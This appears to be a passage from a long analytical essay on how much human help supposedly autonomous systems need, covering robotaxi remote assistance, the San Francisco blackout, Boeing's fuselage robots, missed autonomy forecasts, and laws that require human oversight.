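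In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. That October, several Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests at Tesla's "We, Robot" event. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* (2026), reports that the robots "admitted" to needing human help, presumably meaning that the people speaking through them said so when guests asked. Tesla had not prominently announced this help beforehand.

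Sims also describes a video of an Optimus robot that fell over after copying its operator taking off a headset. He places it at the 2024 event, but it comes from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. The robot did raise its hands to its head before falling, and an operator removing a headset is a natural explanation, though the video doesn't show an operator.

The Norwegian-American company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for a household robot called Neo in October 2025. It told buyers that Neo would do some chores by itself, and that they could book a company employee to operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. The owner has to approve each session and can put rooms off limits. 1X also uses the sessions to train the software. Customers may dislike having a stranger see inside their home through the robot's cameras, but they know about it before paying.

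Neo and Presto Voice therefore differ more clearly in what their companies disclosed than in how much human help they used. A company can openly sell a service in which people do most of the work, as a call centre does, and may plan to automate more of it later. Buyers need to know how often people help, who pays them, and whether the machine can continue if they are busy. They could not learn any of this from Presto's 95 per cent figure.

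Reporters can exaggerate human involvement too. Sims's article first said that Waymo's robotaxis switched control to remote drivers. TechSpot later corrected this, because the remote staff give the cars information but do not drive them. The article also says that Amazon's workers monitored customers, which goes further than The Information's account of labelling and checking.

### Boeing's riveting robots

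Boeing announced in 2014 that robots would take over much of the fuselage assembly for its 777 airliner. Mechanics had been putting in some 60,000 fasteners per fuselage by hand, and Boeing said that more than half of the injuries on the 777 programme happened at this stage. The company employed no hidden operators, but it ran into trouble because putting in rivets is only part of assembling a fuselage.

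The robots worked in pairs, with one outside the fuselage and one inside. The outer robot drilled a hole and inserted a rivet. The inner robot pressed the other end of the rivet flat, clamping the panels together. Two mechanics had previously done this with a rivet gun and a metal bar. Boeing developed the system in Anacortes, Washington, before installing it at its factory in Everett.

In the factory, the two robots had to stay exactly opposite each other along a large curved shell, and Boeing had great difficulty keeping them synchronised. Mechanics had to finish by hand the work the robots left incomplete, and some of the robots' work needed repair. In November 2019, the Seattle Times reported that Boeing was giving up the system after about six years of effort.

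If the robots installed 99 per cent of 60,000 fasteners correctly, mechanics would have to fix the other 600, or 60 at 99.9 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, since Boeing has not published the real ones. Fixing a bad rivet can take much longer than installing a good one, because a mechanic has to find it, reach it and perhaps drill it out. Fixing 600 may therefore take as much time as the robots saved on the other 59,400.

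Boeing replaced the robots with a simpler machine, the flex track, which it already used on the 787. Mechanics attach a flexible rail to the fuselage, and a drill moves along it and makes the holes accurately. Mechanics then insert the fasteners by hand. Boeing said this was more reliable and led to less rework. The company had already used the robots in production, so this was a reversal, but only a partial one because a machine still drilled the holes.

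Airbus has used robots to assemble fuselages, so the Boeing case doesn't show that robots can't do it. In October 2019, a month before the report about Boeing, Airbus opened a line in Hamburg with 20 robots for the smaller A320. Eight were drills on flexible tracks, and the others drilled, sealed and inserted rivets where large sections of the fuselage meet. Airbus had divided the work into narrower tasks, which may be why its robots needed less coordination.

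### Forecasts with dates

People forecasting full autonomy have often made Boeing's mistake of treating a task that a machine could nearly do as if it were the whole job. The table lists some well-known forecasts that included a date.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
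| Simon: machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1965 | 1985 | Nowhere near true in 1985 |
| Ford: a robotaxi service with no steering wheels or pedals | 2016 | 2021 | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2016 | 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| Geoffrey Hinton: software will read scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True of some narrow tasks; hospitals still need radiologists |
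| General Motors: a car without a steering wheel in service | 2018 | 2019 | Missed; the company stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | A small service opened in Austin in 2025, with a monitor in each car |

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, is usually quoted from *The Shape of Automation* (1965) as predicting that machines would be capable of doing any human work within twenty years. The book was more careful than that quotation suggests. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, not how widely they would be used, and he thought people would keep an advantage in jobs that involve handling objects flexibly in rough surroundings. He was badly wrong about the date but much closer about which jobs would be hardest to automate. In 2019, for example, Boeing dropped the robots it used to assemble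 777 fuselages and went back to relying on skilled mechanics.

In October 2016 Tesla supported its forecasts with a video of a car driving through California. The caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In testimony reported by Reuters in 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, said that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park. He also said that the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could already buy, which the caption did not mention.

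Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Software has since become good at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses a lot of this software, had about 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

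In a study of Vancouver hospitals published in 2013, radiologists spent only about 36 per cent of their working time reading images. They also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. Software that halved the time they spent on images would therefore free about 18 per cent of their day, and hospitals could easily use that up by ordering more scans.

The list above is not a fair sample of forecasts, because people remember bold predictions that failed and companies have reasons to announce early dates even if their engineers doubt them. But a wider collection shows a similar pattern. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. The forecasters wrote in different decades, so the date that many of them predicted moved later over time.

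Some of the missed forecasts came true late. A computer became the best chess player 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat now carry paying passengers in several cities, although they still rely on remote staff. Concluding in 1970 that computers would never beat the world champion would have been a worse mistake than Simon's.

### Experts who expected too little

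More recent forecasts of AI test scores have instead been too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) about several tests, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts on average gave this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025.

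In 2026 the institute reported that recent results on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress, even after seeing several years of rapid improvement. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the earlier surprise.

These errors are compatible with the overconfident forecasts about cars and radiologists, because a benchmark is more like the graded photographs from Thailand than like the clinic. Its designers choose the problems, write them out clearly and decide in advance what counts as correct. Software can improve very quickly at such problems while the surrounding job still needs people, so a high score on coding problems doesn't show how much help an AI agent will need on a real software project. But a sceptic who predicted slow progress on benchmarks because of the broken promises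 about cars would have been wrong repeatedly.

Forecasting how many operators a system will need requires a record of how often people have to help, and how that changes. Such records are scarce. Presto Voice and Google's eye software both had impressive accuracy figures, but a restaurant or clinic could not have used those figures to work out how many people it would still need.

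## Robotaxis: the driver leaves the car and remote staff take up the exceptions

Robotaxi companies log when their cars request human help, a kind of record that Presto's customers lacked, but they don't publish these logs. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often people helped their machines. All seven declined to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies said more about how the help works and who provides it.

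Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026 its roughly 3,000 cars were making more than 400,000 paid trips a week with nobody in the driver's seat. About 70 remote staff were on duty at any moment to respond to requests for guidance sent by the cars.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a delivery van is stopped in a Waymo car's lane on a narrow street. If the software can't determine whether the van is about to move, it sends a question and a view of the scene to Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's system passes the question to an available assistant who is qualified to answer that type of request. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

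The assistant looks at the scene and answers, for instance by suggesting a path around the van. This takes a few seconds, during which the software keeps control of the car and continues to compute its own solution. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before the assistant replies. If it still needs the reply, it checks the suggested path against current sensor data and can follow the path, wait or reject the suggestion. In one Waymo video, the car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter the path. After answering, the assistant returns to a shared pool and may next help a car in another city.

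Many requests are simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car between requests, so an assistant is in the loop for one question at a time rather than on the loop, supervising the whole journey.

### Helping a car and driving it

A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer because the car does its own braking. Delay is much more serious for a remote driver, who would have to steer and brake in real time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels four metres in that time.

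The companies differ in how far they let remote staff go:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, except for a tool that edges a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which staff had used only in training by February 2026 | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
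| Aurora (lorries) | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

Tesla's operators can also move a car a short distance, restart its systems or change its destination. They may take direct control only after everything else has failed. Tesla says it allows this because an operator can move a badly placed car sooner than a field worker or firefighter can reach it.

Markey's office considers long delays dangerous in remote assistance too, but acknowledges that no research has established what length of delay is unsafe. It has better evidence that wrong answers are dangerous. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would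 ignore unsafe advice.

That assurance is more convincing when the software can check the advice against what it has detected. It can reject a path that leads into a detected cyclist, but it is less able to catch an assistant's wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself. A faster connection would not necessarily have prevented the school bus incident.

### How many cars each person looks after

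About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. With 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, there are about 43 cars per assistant, but some of those cars are parked or charging. Waymo says the fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 cars are moving at any moment, or about 23 per assistant.

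Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later stopped funding, gave similar numbers in November 2023. It told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that a car received help about every four or five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The New York Times had reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, but most of them did jobs other than remote assistance. Waymo's assistants may look after only slightly more moving cars than Cruise's did, even though the reported ratios, 43 and 20 cars per assistant, seem far apart.

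A commentator quoted by Human Progress argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. This is right if it refers to driving time. Even if all 70 assistants worked without a pause, each moving car would have a person's attention for at most about 4 per cent of the time (70/1,600).

But the same staff could also handle frequent requests. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can give 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The real rate must be lower, since the assistants can't be busy every second, but we can't tell how much lower from the number of staff. The commentator also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and have since relaxed the rule. A ratio set by regulators is even weaker evidence of how often the cars need help.

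Tesla disclosed where its remote operators work but not how many it has. Its Austin service began with a human monitor in each car. Tesla (2026) told California's utilities regulator that remote operators in Austin supported this service and that others in the San Francisco Bay Area served as backup.

In the Bay Area, Tesla carries passengers in cars with a human driver using its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software. Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* describes this as a chauffeur service. Tesla's filing describes the drivers as part of its California service and the remote operators as support for Austin, although Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* presents them as two layers of one system.

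### Fan-out, and what happens when requests triple

Two quantities determine how many cars one assistant can help. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a car can drive between requests, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the assistant spends on each one. While one car drives unattended, the assistant has time to help *NT*/*IT* others. Adding back that one car gives

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

Suppose each car asks for help every 30 minutes and each request takes 30 seconds. The neglect time is then 29.5 minutes, and the fan-out is 29.5/0.5 + 1 = 60. A fleet of 3,000 cars would keep 3,000/60 = 50 assistants busy on average. (Waymo has not published either time, so these are invented figures.)

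A company with 50 assistants would often keep cars waiting, because requests don't arrive evenly. If the cars request help independently, the number of assistants needed at a given moment varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. On an ordinary day, 70 assistants would be comfortably enough, because 70 is nearly three standard deviations above the average and all of them would be busy less than 1 per cent of the time.

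If something made every car request help three times as often, the fleet would need 150 assistants but have only 70. About 300 requests would arrive each minute and the assistants could answer 140, so the queue would grow by about 160 a minute.

The growth eventually slows, but only because waiting cars don't send new requests. The assistants still answer 140 requests a minute, so 3,000 cars take about 21.4 minutes (3,000/140) to get one answer each. In that time, a car drives for 9.5 minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for the remaining 11.4. About 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are therefore standing still at any moment, whereas there was hardly any waiting before the requests tripled.

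### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But in some cases a car would first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

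According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, the company detected the first dark traffic lights at about noon, and its cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and tried to get its cars parked or back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

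The calculation with 3,000 cars shows how this could happen to a fleet that had seemed well staffed. If 829 cars each requested 30 seconds of help every three minutes, they alone would need 138 assistants. Waymo's figure of 70 dates from two months later, and the number on duty that evening may have been different, but the company concedes that there were more requests than its staff could handle. The requests were no longer independent, because one fault had caused hundreds of cars to need the same help at once.

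The assistants' location probably made little difference, although Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, was incredulous that a city emergency should depend on people in the Philippines. The connection from there adds only about a fifth of a second to each exchange, and the cars were waiting for minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). This seems fair, although the software was designed to request confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo could have removed that check as its fleet grew, hired more people for emergencies, or suspended the service sooner.

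Tesla pointed out to the regulator that its own cars had completed all their rides that day. Each car had a driver, who could look at a dark junction and decide when to cross. The comparison is evidence of the value of having someone on the spot, but it can't be used to judge whether Tesla's software could have completed the rides without a driver.

Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer questions to remote staff, and it alerts its staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It also says it can bring in more people during a major incident, but at a hearing in March 2026 it could not say how many. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if the staff can't keep up.

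### When a stopped car is in the way

A robotaxi's safe stop protects its passengers and reduces the chance that it will hit something, but unlike Perseverance stopping on Mars, it can block people who need to get past and put them in danger. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports three such cases from the blackout. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine heading for a burning building. A third was in the way at the substation where the outage began, and firefighters had to take time to move it.

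Emergency dispatchers trying to report these cars made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were receiving about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual, nearly all of them unrelated to robotaxis.

A firefighter who finds a robotaxi in the way first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car, they can release it so that the firefighter can drive it away. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved robotaxis, and it suspects that others went unreported because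 its staff had more urgent work.

Six months before the blackout, which Waymo called a "novel challenge", the city had seen a smaller version of the same problem. In June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was in operation, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The City and County of San Francisco had warned in August 2023, in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), that interference from driverless cars would strain already stretched services. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that companies were relying too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

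Safe stops have gone wrong in other incidents too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. The cars belonged to Cruise, which blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. In Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over because of bad weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026, also in Austin, a Waymo car obstructed an ambulance going to a mass shooting.

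The worst case occurred in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software did not register that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over to a safer place out of the traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. The dragging happened after the car had stopped, although Tandon and colleagues blame the sudden stop for making her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

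Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters. This would help when an officer is present and the car can move, but it would not have cleared the queue during the blackout, when many cars were waiting at junctions with nobody directing traffic.

### Why companies keep people for the exceptions

A company has a financial reason to automate an exception if

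*n* × *c* > *K*,

where *n* is the number of times it occurs in a year, *c* is the cost of a person's answer, and *K* is the yearly cost of automating it, including testing and the likely cost of the software's mistakes. Suppose an assistant costs $25 an hour, so a 30-second answer costs about 21 cents. Waymo's cars drive about 208 million miles a year. If they meet a certain exception every 100 miles, people's answers to it cost about $430,000 a year, and a team of engineers might be worth paying to get rid of it. If they meet it every 100,000 miles, the answers cost $430, which wouldn't pay an engineer for a day.

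This boundary shifts as the fleet grows. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. With nearly seven times as many cars as in February 2026, each kind of exception would occur about seven times as often, and more kinds would be worth automating. A person would still be cheaper for rarer ones, so a company that only wants to save money should gradually reduce its requests per mile but stop well before they reach zero.

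Vogt made almost this argument about Cruise in 2023, writing that its cars already needed help so rarely that reducing it much further would bring little benefit, and that human review was useful in some situations. At the assumed wage, Waymo's 70 posts cost about $294,000 a week, or 74 cents a ride. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's California miles now carry no passenger. Waymo would probably gain more by finding riders for some of those miles than by dismissing every assistant.

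The inequality leaves out harm to other people. Waymo doesn't pay for a late ambulance or for a dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, so it has too little financial reason to keep extra assistants for a blackout that might happen once a year. This is a good argument for rules such as the California law that has required companies since July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

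The assistants' answers can also reduce *K*. Each request leaves a record of what the sensors detected, what the software couldn't resolve, what the assistant answered and what happened next. Engineers can use these records to train the software, replay the scene with a new version, or find the most common exceptions. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says it records its sessions and reviews them to improve the product, but doesn't specify whether it trains software on them.

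This has limits as a way of eliminating the assistants. The rarest exceptions supply the fewest examples to learn from. If an assistant gives a wrong answer, as in the school bus case, engineers have to catch the mistake before the software learns from it.

### What the safety record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix and the rest in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo has compared its crashes over those miles with those of an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

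On this measure, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, a difference of 841. This implies that they had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer, a difference of 55, which implies about three instead of 58. Differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although outside researchers have reviewed some of its safety work. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police. The cars did worse than human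 drivers in Austin. The study used older data and a different measure of crashes, so its percentage need not match Waymo's.

Quartz (2026) mentions two further limits. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's total mileage has only recently approached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to assess deaths, so it supports much firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths. According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, its human benchmark covers surface streets, which leaves out freeways. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so beating it doesn't establish that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car.

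The record also comes from cars that had remote assistants available, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars would have been without them, or how many of the trips they could have completed. A crash count also leaves out the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, because the delay didn't involve a collision.

### Autonomy with support, or a driver moved elsewhere

Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody is driving the cars remotely. Waymo replies that its software does all the driving and that its assistants only give advice. The two sides agree about what the assistants do but disagree about whether a car that needs such advice should count as autonomous.

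In Waymo's cars, software now steers, brakes and watches the road, as the driver used to. Remote staff have taken over only a small part of the driver's job, working out what to do in odd situations. They aren't driving the cars from another building, because seventy people can't drive 1,600 moving cars, and an assistant who takes several seconds to answer can't prevent a collision.

But the service still needs staff on call, so nobody should describe it as fully autonomous in the sense of running without them. The blackout showed that Waymo's cars could avoid crashing without prompt human help but needed it to keep a taxi service running. Waymo uses "fully autonomous" to mean that the software does the driving, which is reasonable for engineers but easily misleads passengers and city officials.

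Mindell's claim holds only if remote staff are more than a temporary stage, so it matters whether requests for help are becoming less frequent. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" its requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. This may well be true, since Waymo has strong reasons to automate the most common exceptions. However, the company withheld the figures as trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not a meaningful measure of the software's performance.

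The planned growth of the fleet will provide a rough check. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 assistants on duty. If Waymo managed with the same 70, each car would have to take up about 85 per cent less of their time. Waymo could publish the number of assistants on duty and the miles driven each quarter, which would let outsiders see the trend without giving away much.

Another weakness of remote help is that it works only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that wrongly classifies a closed lane as open sends no request, so everything looks normal to the remote assistants. A falling request rate could even conceal this problem.

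This may be part of what went wrong on California's freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and paused the service in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software. After freeway service resumed, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

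On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also suspended its freeway service in other states but kept carrying passengers on California's ordinary streets.

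Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Drivers therefore returned to the car there after the company had tried running a public service without them. Their return supports Mindell's claim better than the use of remote assistants does, because the assistants were part of the service all along. However, the drivers may leave again once the regulator is satisfied.

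## Responsibility: laws, suppliers and insurers that require a person

California's ban put drivers back in Waymo's cars on freeways because the regulator considered the software dangerous there. Laws and contracts may also require a person even where the machine performs well. Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 99 claims in 100 correctly. A claimant who is wrongly refused will want someone to answer for the harm. Another claimant, who lost her papers in a fire, needs someone with the authority to waive the rule about original documents. A tribunal may later question whoever was responsible for a decision. More accurate software would wrongly refuse fewer claims, but the office would still need someone to waive rules and answer the tribunal's questions.

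An organisation can pay for harm without an operator in the loop, as the owner of a lift does when its automatic doors injure someone. But waiving a rule requires someone who can act on the individual case. Criminal punishment also depends on individuals, since a court can fine a company but can't imprison it.

### Four legal duties

Four sets of rules show how much the legal requirement for a person can vary.

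| Rule | What people must do | Power to intervene | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use | Disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Be available to a driverless vehicle | Approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off | In force since 2021 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Varies with the weapon | Revised in 2023; doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons |
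| EU air operations rules | Fly an airliner as a crew of at least two | Either pilot can take the controls | In force; decision on smaller crews due in 2030 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

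However, the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. It is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

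Article 14 doesn't apply to military systems, or directly to cars and airliners. Germany has its own law for driverless vehicles, which can operate in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. This person doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If a parked van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle may not break the traffic rule by itself. It has to stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle can cross the line, but it must not do so if it detects that crossing would endanger anyone.

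The German supervisor does much the same work as Waymo's remote assistants, but for a different reason. Waymo's car requests help when its software cannot determine with confidence what to do. The German vehicle may have found a good way round the van and still need a person's permission to use it. Better software would reduce Waymo's requests, but it would not reduce the German ones unless the law also changed. The German vehicle's owner must also have liability insurance that covers the supervisor, so an injured person has someone to claim against and an insurer to pay.

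The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The designers of such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but the directive doesn't require this judgement to come just before each attack. A commander might exercise it beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

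Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some, including weapons that an operator supervises and can stop while they defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. A ship's crew facing twenty missiles at once couldn't approve each shot in time.

The four rules require people at different times. Pilots are present throughout the flight, the German supervisor acts when the vehicle needs approval, and a commander may make the last decision before the weapon leaves the ground. Article 14 leaves the timing mostly to the system's maker and user. A company could comply with one rule with far less human involvement than another would require.

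### One pilot at the controls

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and on all commercial jets. Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that these flights would need fewer pilots. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would leave one pilot in charge from take-off to landing.

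The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as two. Dutch and German aerospace researchers carried out the detailed assessment, using earlier studies, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

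One difficulty is noticing when the lone pilot falls ill. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite a simulation study in which a fellow pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can see sweat or closing eyes, and can ask whether something is wrong. Cameras and heart-rate sensors were less reliable. Software could also look for illogical commands, but a pilot may give no commands for long periods during the cruise.

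The sleeping pilot might not be much help right after waking. Earlier research suggested that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The project's experiment found no effect on performance, but it had few participants. In another experiment, most pilots had difficulty following a procedure that gave the woken pilot a fixed time to recover. Several thought this unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the woken pilot was the captain.

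Nobody had found an adequate replacement for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's work. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for most of a period planned to last up to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between breaks.

These findings don't prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise would be more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The existing rule remained because EASA required evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two and did not get it.

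IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, went further than EASA and argued that automation can't make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. IFALPA has a professional interest in keeping two pilots, but its points about illness and fatigue may still be valid. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports that Airbus accepted the conclusions for the foreseeable future, and quotes EASA as calling single-pilot operations "not foreseeable in the next decade".

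EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It now wants manufacturers to introduce the new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots. This partly avoids the problem NASA had in testing the Shuttle's automatic landing. A drowsiness detector, for example, can build up a record over thousands of flights while a second pilot is there to notice what it misses. Those flights would provide less evidence of how a pilot copes alone for two hours.

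### The observer in Aurora's lorries

A private company can bring a person back even if the law allows the machine to run without one. Aurora began running driverless lorries commercially between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, but put a person back in the driver's seat less than three weeks later.

The request came from PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth lorries and had supplied the vehicles. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), said PACCAR was concerned about certain prototype parts in the vehicle itself. He considered the observer unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route, but agreed because PACCAR was a long-standing partner. The observer, who had ridden in the back on some trips, moved to the front.

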